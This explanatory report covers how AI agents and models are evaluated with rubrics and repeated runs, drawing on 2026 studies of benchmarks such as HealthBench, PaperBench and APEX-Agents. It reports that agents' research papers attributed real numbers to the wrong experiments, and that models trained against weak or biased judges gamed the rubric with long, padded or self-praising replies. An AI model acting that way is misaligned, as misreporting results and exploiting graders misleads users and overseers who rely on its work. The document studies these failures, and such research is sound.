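Checking a result on a public benchmark can also be expensive. Repeating o1's attempt at all 20 PaperBench papers once would cost about $9,300, including grading. Outsiders could check an existing run more cheaply if they had its records, but developers often don't publish them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

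### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

To keep out unsupported results, a criterion might require every number in a research paper to appear in the agent's result files. A paper can meet this criterion even if it attributes numbers to the wrong experiments.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for such numbers in the papers that nine agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of unsolved research problems. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Annotators decided whether each number came from the experiment that the paper described. They saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could consult other files.

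Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Among the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right source and 47 to a wrong one, and found no source for six. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were real numbers from the wrong source. Correcting for how the team chose the sample lowers that share to 81%.

The sample deliberately included many easy-to-trace numbers, so 53 out of 211 isn't the rate for whole papers. The weighted figures imply that roughly 23% to 31% of numbers lacked support, depending on the sample.

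Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or a single run's result as the mean of several. Others reported the baseline's result as the new method's. One paper gave a multiplier of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as a time in seconds. These mistakes could come from careless record-keeping, and the files don't show whether any agent intended to mislead.

The labels are reasonably reliable. After the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules, the two annotators agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, and kappa rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

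The obvious automatic test, checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. To guard against coincidence, it approves a number only if that number matches better than ten slightly altered versions of itself. The program approved 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were correctly sourced. It missed about half of the correctly sourced numbers, so failing the test doesn't prove that a number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted far more of the correctly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

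A rubric's author can improve the wording by requiring each number to come from the run the paper describes. The benchmark's rubrics already include such criteria, but only about 2.4 per submission, so the judge checks just a few headline figures. Papers by Claude Opus 5.5 did well on those criteria, yet the program could confirm only 14% of their numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that many of the less prominent numbers in Opus 5.5's papers are hard to trace, but they would need a larger labelled sample to be sure.

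### From verdicts to a reward

Developers now also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high score, called the reward. The model writes several replies to a request, and a judge grades each one against the rubric. A formula, often the weighted sum that benchmarks use, turns the verdicts into a reward for each reply. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

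Suppose a model writes four versions of the cat-sitting note that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. Training strengthens the patterns in the note that scored above average, weakens those in the note that scored below it, and leaves those in the other two largely unchanged. After thousands of such steps, even a small flaw in the scoring can have a large effect on the model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why a weighted sum encourages shortcuts. If *p* is the chance that a reply meets a criterion and *w* is that criterion's weight, then for a rubric with only positive weights:

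expected reward = (sum of *w* × *p* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of all *w*)

This formula doesn't account for difficulty. In the cat-sitting rubric, the advice about refused food has a weight of 3, the vet's number 2 and the page limit 1. A model therefore gains as much from learning to meet the two easy criteria as from learning to meet the harder medical one. In a long rubric, it can collect many easy points and still miss the most important decision.

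### Health models that improved only by the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether gains from training on rubrics persist under different judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the replies by the same rubrics.

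With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met at each check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weaker judge also lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain before training ended, while the other model was still improving.

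A better judge therefore prevented much of the damage, but the rubrics had their own flaws. With the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained by GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for including something, so long replies with more mistakes could still score well.

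*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal between HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and its shared Consensus criteria. The study trained Qwen3-4B on separate medical rubrics, and a judge from a different model family scored the results.

| Reward used in training | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
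| Weighted sum, with replies 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When trained on the usual weighted sum, the model did better on the conversation-specific criteria but lost more than half its score on the Consensus criteria. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both Consensus criteria for the case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text. Length bias alone doesn't explain the drop, because shorter replies did hardly any better.

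Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so the scoring formula caused part of it. But every version in the table still scored far below the untrained model on the Consensus criteria. Adding material still earned points across groups, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics contain too little about what to avoid, probably accounts for some of the remaining loss.

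To isolate the effect of a biased judge, Wang and colleagues repeated their HealthBench training with a known bias in the reward, a bonus for self-praising replies. The model's HealthBench score ended at 36.1, below both its starting score of 42.8 and the 47.4 it reached without the bonus.

No humans rated the replies in any of these comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but this doesn't show that clinicians would share its overall preference for the untrained model.

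### Faraday, an agent trained to replicate research

Falck and colleagues report a more encouraging result from Replica, which has 310 tasks based on 100 papers. An agent gets an hour and a small share of one GPU to rebuild each missing figure, usually by running a smaller version of the original experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the figure. The rubric covers how well the agent's figure matches the original, whether it supports the paper's claim, how faithful the experiment is, how well the agent used its computing budget and whether the agent behaved honestly.

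The judge, GPT-5.5, can see the original figure and run the agent's code. It scores each part from 0 to 1, and the average becomes the reward. Later in training, the team averaged three separate gradings to reduce noise.

To compare the judge with people, 19 researchers ranked six attempts at each of ten tasks. The table uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship.

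| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 |
| Judge with a general prompt and people | 0.15 |
| Two people | 0.30 |
| Two gradings by the rubric judge | 0.66 |

A tau of 0.19 means that the judge and a person ordered about 60% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. Two people agreed on about 65%. The team chose tasks on which its two judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. When the judges ranked a pair of attempts differently, people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not statistically significant. The rubric judge is much more consistent than people, but this study offers only weak evidence that it applies the same standards they do.

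The trained agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Falck and colleagues trained it on 242 machine-learning tasks and held back 68 tasks from other sciences for testing. Before training, it was the weakest agent they tested. Afterwards, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

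Faraday therefore learned something that carries over to new papers. But the same kind of rubric judge graded both the training and the test, so this could include how to get high scores from that judge. The team hid the rubrics from Faraday, but this offers limited protection, because an agent still learns from its rewards what the judge scores highly.

People confirmed some of the gains, placing Faraday above both rivals in 71% of 41 blind rankings, compared with the 33% expected by chance. However, the team had chosen only attempts on which the judge already scored Faraday far ahead, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

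### Telling better work from better scores

A model can be trained on a rubric without getting worse at everything else. If the criteria describe good work and the judge applies them well, learning to meet them should improve the model's work. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics edited by physicians produced larger gains than the unedited drafts, both on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard, a general test of chatbots. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained a model to imitate example replies released with the medical rubrics. Its Consensus score rose from 54.1 to 66.3, so the medical data weren't the problem.

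Gains on a second benchmark are useful evidence that a model has really improved, but they don't prove it. *Health-SCORE* (2026) sensibly tests its models on physicians' criteria instead of the rubrics used in training, but two sets of rubrics can both reward long, complete replies. Arena-Hard can also miss damage, since some of the models that learned to exploit a biased judge in Wang and colleagues' study lost little or nothing on it.

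Several tests together would separate better work from better scoring:

| Test after training | If the work improved | If mainly the scoring improved |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another model family uses the same rubric | Most of the gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Other experts write new criteria, including faults to avoid | The score rises | The score stays flat or falls |
| Experts compare old and new outputs blind, without a rubric | They prefer the new outputs | They have no preference or prefer the old ones |

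The third test is the most informative if the tasks are a random sample and the experts have time to check facts. AI judges are a poor substitute for experts here. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians compared models' answers blind. GPT-5 agreed with them least of the five AI judges, and in one set of comparisons it chose its own answer every time. Falck and colleagues say Faraday would need a larger human study on randomly chosen tasks. They could also run the agent on PaperBench, where each paper's authors approved its rubric.

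## Partial credit, full success and repeated runs

A reliable agent finishes the whole task every time, but an average partial score measures neither completion nor consistency. An agent that averages 50% might complete half of its tasks and score zero on the rest, or it might get half credit on every task and complete none. One run per task also doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again.

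Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define reliability more broadly, using four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much harm those failures do. To measure whether outcomes repeat, they give each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so consistency helps a user only if the agent also succeeds. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

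### One shopping list under five scoring rules

Suppose a user asks for five products, each of which must pass four checks: it is the right type, costs no more than a set price, is in stock and has a working link. The agent's list fails three of the 20 checks. The three failures could be on three different products or all on one.

| Scoring rule | Failures on three products | Failures on one product |
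|---|---|---|
| Share of checks met | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |
| Share of products that pass all their checks | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Success if more than 75% of checks are met | Success | Success |
| Success if more than 90% of checks are met | Failure | Failure |
| Success only if every check is met | Failure | Failure |

Both lists have the same plain average, although one has four usable products and the other only two. Counting complete products, as Mind2Web 2 does with its critical criteria, shows the difference. A full success rate does not show it, because both lists fail.

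Thresholds also vary between benchmarks. PaperBenchX requires more than 90%, so a list with one failed check would succeed but a list with two would not. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires only 75% on its 300 tasks, which include scheduling, reading charts and advising simulated clients. That score includes recovery from software errors, and an attempt that meets no errors gets full marks for recovery, so it can pass with less than 75% on the task itself. Moving the threshold between 70% and 80% hardly changed the order of the models, but a user may still have to correct work that passes.

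The choice of scoring rule also makes a large difference to real results. The best agent in PaperBenchX averaged 59% but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks.

### Success at least once, success every time and the worst run

Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. C(*n*, *k*) stands for the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. Researchers commonly use three measures:

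- **Success at least once in *k* runs** (written pass@k) is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*).
- **Success in all *k* runs** (written pass^k) is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*).
- **The worst of *k* runs** is the lowest partial score among *k* runs, averaged over every way of choosing them.

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, its success rate per run is 60%. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, nine contain at least one success and three contain two, so the agent succeeds at least once in two runs 90% of the time and both times 30% of the time. If three replies score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, the worse of two scores 0.43 on average, and the worst of all three scores 0.3.

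Measuring whether an agent succeeds in at least one of several runs is useful when someone can recognise the successful run. For example, a user given three shopping lists can open the links and keep the correct one. A hospital can't choose this way if its agent enters prescriptions on every run, because the failed runs also take effect.

### Agents succeed repeatedly on the same tasks

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 70% chance of rebooking a flight correctly. Over three independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3³) but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time (0.7³). This calculation works for a single task but can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark's average success rate, because some tasks are much harder than others.

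OpenAI Deep Research completed 28% of the tasks in *Mind2Web 2* per run. If it had had an independent 28% chance on every task each run, it would have completed about 63% of them at least once in three runs (1 − 0.72³), but it completed only 40%. It failed the other 60% all three times and completed the rest much more often than 28% of the time.

These numbers also limit how often it could have succeeded in all three runs. A 28% success rate over three runs means 84 successes per 100 tasks, spread over 40 tasks. It must therefore have succeeded in all three runs on between 4 and 22 of those 40, or about 4% to 22% of all tasks.

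People's failures were less concentrated on particular tasks. One person often avoids a careless mistake that another makes. At least one of the three people assigned to each task succeeded on 83% of the tasks, fairly close to the 90% expected if every attempt had the same independent 54% chance of success, which was people's overall rate.

The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed each of the 100 PhysicianBench cases, calculated from the averages Liu and colleagues published.

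| Successes in three runs | Cases | Cases expected if each had the same 46.3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 15 |
| 1 | 13 | 40 |
| 2 | 21 | 35 |
| 3 | 28 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 completed 62 of the 100 cases at least once, but it also failed 34 of those 62 at least once. Liu and colleagues report 57.4% for success at least once, which can't come from simply counting 100 cases. It matches a formula that draws three times at random from the three runs and can pick the same run more than once. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives a consistency of about 0.70 for GPT-5.5's runs, and more than half of that comes from the 38 cases it never completed.

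Different agents also tend to succeed on the same tasks. In PaperBenchX, 80 of 930 attempts scored above 90%, and all 80 were on 22 of the 93 tasks. If each agent's successes had been spread randomly across the tasks, about 55 tasks would have had at least one success. PaperBenchX has only one scored attempt per agent on each task, so it can't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task.

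### Repeated runs in 2026

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) ran eight agents eight times on each of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. Professionals wrote an average of four criteria per task and included only essential requirements. An attempt succeeds if it meets every criterion.

The table compares these results with those from three other tests. Programs graded the last two without a rubric. Figures based on different numbers of runs are not directly comparable, because more runs give an agent more chances both to succeed once and to fail once.

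| Agent and test | Tasks | Runs per task | Success per run | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, APEX-Agents | 480 | 8 | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2, APEX-Agents | 480 | 8 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, APEX-Agents | 480 | 8 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, APEX-Agents | 480 | 8 | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5, PhysicianBench | 100 | 3 | 46.3% | 62% | 28% |
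| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 87 | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 50 | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed about 176 of the APEX tasks at least once but only about 64 in every run. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same success rate per run, but Opus 4.5 succeeded on fewer different tasks and had more tasks that it completed in every run.

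Claw-Eval gives a clearer example of two agents that differ mainly in consistency. Ye and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 165 of 199 text tasks at least once, but Sonnet passed 135 all three times, while Gemini passed 115. Results varied between runs even though the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 140 tasks all three times, though Sonnet had a higher average score. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best average and the best consistency don't go together, but Opus's five-task lead is weak evidence for this.

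Unreliable software makes agents less consistent. Ye and colleagues caused up to 60% of agents' calls to simulated services to fail or slow down. The agents could usually work around the faults, so the share of tasks they completed at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share they completed in all three fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

The Agents' Last Exam results come from Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They also ran five agents five times each on 50 of the tasks, and between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between passing, partial and failing scores. Among tasks that an agent passed at first but that then gave varying results, the repeat runs scored lower on average for every agent. A list of tasks that an agent solved in one run therefore includes some lucky successes.

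Measured consistency is uncertain. In one set of repeated runs, 25% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 87 tasks changed category. In another set, which used the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, 46% changed category.

A current agent can be very consistent on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got full credit in all five runs on 42 of the 50 tasks, in four runs on two tasks and never on the other six. Not all results from newer agents are this consistent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had mixed results over five runs on 21 of the 43 tasks it passed in its first run.

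*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports that for one type of task, 11 of 13 agents had no task they completed correctly in all three attempts. It concludes that the same failures recur. This result alone doesn't establish that, because an agent that succeeded at random 30% of the time would complete fewer than 3% of tasks three times in a row. The share of tasks each agent completed at least once would show whether it could do these tasks at all.

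### HealthBench and the worst of several replies

A patient usually sees one reply, so the average score describes what a typical patient gets. But a service that answers thousands of similar questions will give some patients its worst replies. Berger and colleagues report that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third below the average, so a model that averaged 0.60 would fall to about 0.40. They don't name the model or the number of replies, which matters because the worst of 16 replies will normally score lower than the worst of two.

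*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) found similar or larger drops on its own medical cases. Each model answered 60 cases ten times. The worst-of-ten score was about a third below the starting score for the best model, and two-thirds below it for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

Both findings date from 2025 and don't show how much the replies of current models vary. Newer data from *InclusionMed* could show this, because each model answered every HealthBench Professional case eight times, which is enough to calculate a worst-of-eight score. The published score, however, is the average of all 4,200 grades per model.

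The worst of several scores can also reflect a mistake by the judge, because each additional reply gives the judge another chance to be too harsh. Researchers can measure this effect by having the judge grade the same output repeatedly. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) graded each of 400 code changes five times against a fixed rubric. The judge's verdicts were more consistent without extended reasoning than with a medium amount, but the test didn't compare accuracy between the two settings.

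### What 20, 93 or 130 tasks can show

The table gives 95% confidence intervals, on benchmarks of different sizes, for an agent that attempts each task once and completes about 40% of them. All the intervals use Sediqin and colleagues' method.

| Tasks | Completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| 93 | 37 | 30% to 50% |
| 130 | 52 | 32% to 49% |
| 480 | 192 | 36% to 44% |

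If researchers repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the same large pool and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate for that pool. This assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but benchmark tasks rarely are. PaperBench's 20 papers, for example, come from authors who agreed to help. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from random sampling, so it does not account for bias in how the tasks were chosen.

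The interval for the best agent in PaperBenchX, which succeeded on 13 of 93 tasks, runs from 8% to 22%. It overlaps with the interval for an agent with seven successes (4% to 15%). Overlap doesn't prove that two agents are equally good, because both attempted the same tasks. Vidgen and colleagues use a better test, which compares two agents on the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. They could not distinguish Gemini 3 Flash from GPT-5.2 with this test, but found both significantly better than the other six agents.

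The *Mind2Web 2* paper argues that 130 tasks are enough to tell systems apart because each contains dozens or hundreds of checks. But, like PaperBench's leaves, checks on the same task often pass or fail together. A standard formula gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative about the average score:

effective number = total criteria ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of criteria per task and *r* is the correlation between criteria in the same task. PaperBenchX has 3,168 criteria, or about 34 per task. They would count as 3,168 independent tests if *r* were 0, about 290 if *r* were 0.3, and only 93, one per task, if *r* were 1. Detailed rubrics can therefore make partial scores more precise, but by much less than if the criteria were independent. They don't make the full success rate more precise, because it has only one outcome per task.

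Whole tasks can also be related, as in APEX, where 480 tasks share 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files. Vidgen and colleagues treated the tasks as independent when they calculated an interval of 20.7% to 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. If an agent does better in some workplaces than in others, the true uncertainty is larger.

Adding new tasks reduces the error in an average score more than repeating the same ones does. In Sediqin and colleagues' data for Claude Sonnet 4.6, differences between tasks account for 78% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs for 22%. With one run on each of 87 tasks, the standard error of the average score would be about 4.6 points. Five runs per task would lower it only to 4.2, while one run on each of 174 tasks would lower it to 3.2 with less than half as many runs.

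Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same benchmark, because both face the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times on 500 tasks. It calculates, as cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs and detecting one point takes about 36. Halving the improvement to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also criticizes papers for too often reporting a success rate from a single run.

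### The case for each kind of score

Partial credit is best for tracking progress on tasks that agents can't yet finish. With an all-or-nothing rule, the first PaperBench tests couldn't have shown which agents were getting closer to finishing. Partial scores can also show where work goes wrong, as PaperBenchX's separate scores for modelling, execution and validation do. Vidgen and colleagues add that partial scores can be more useful for training, because an agent gets some reward for an incomplete improvement.

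Partial-credit scores are less informative about how much work an agent saves. A user whose shopping list scores 85% doesn't know which three of the 20 checks failed, and may have to repeat them all to find out. Full success is closer to what the user needs, a list that requires no correction.

But a full success rate that requires every criterion is less sensible when some criteria are minor, because missing any one of them counts as failure. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, weights its criteria from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). In an invented rubric with nine critical criteria and one that is nice to have, a report that misses only the minor one scores 90 ÷ 91, or 99%, and a report that misses only one critical criterion scores 81 ÷ 91, or 89%. Both would count as failures.

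A 90% threshold would separate these two reports, but on a rubric with 20 critical criteria, a report that missed one would still score 95% and pass. Requiring every critical criterion and giving partial credit for the rest is safer. Vidgen and colleagues do something similar by including only essential criteria. This still depends on carefully written tasks and rubrics. When experts attempted 96 tasks they hadn't written, they exposed minor problems with the instructions, rubric or other details in about 10% of them.

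The judge's errors also affect full success more than partial credit, and they accumulate when an agent must succeed on every run. In a test on 747 verdicts, the APEX judge wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that experts marked as met. If such errors were independent, a flawless agent would pass a task with four criteria 93% of the time, but eight times in a row only 54% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the judge made no mistakes on the experts' own 480 model answers. Its errors may be concentrated in work that is correct but looks different from what the experts wrote.
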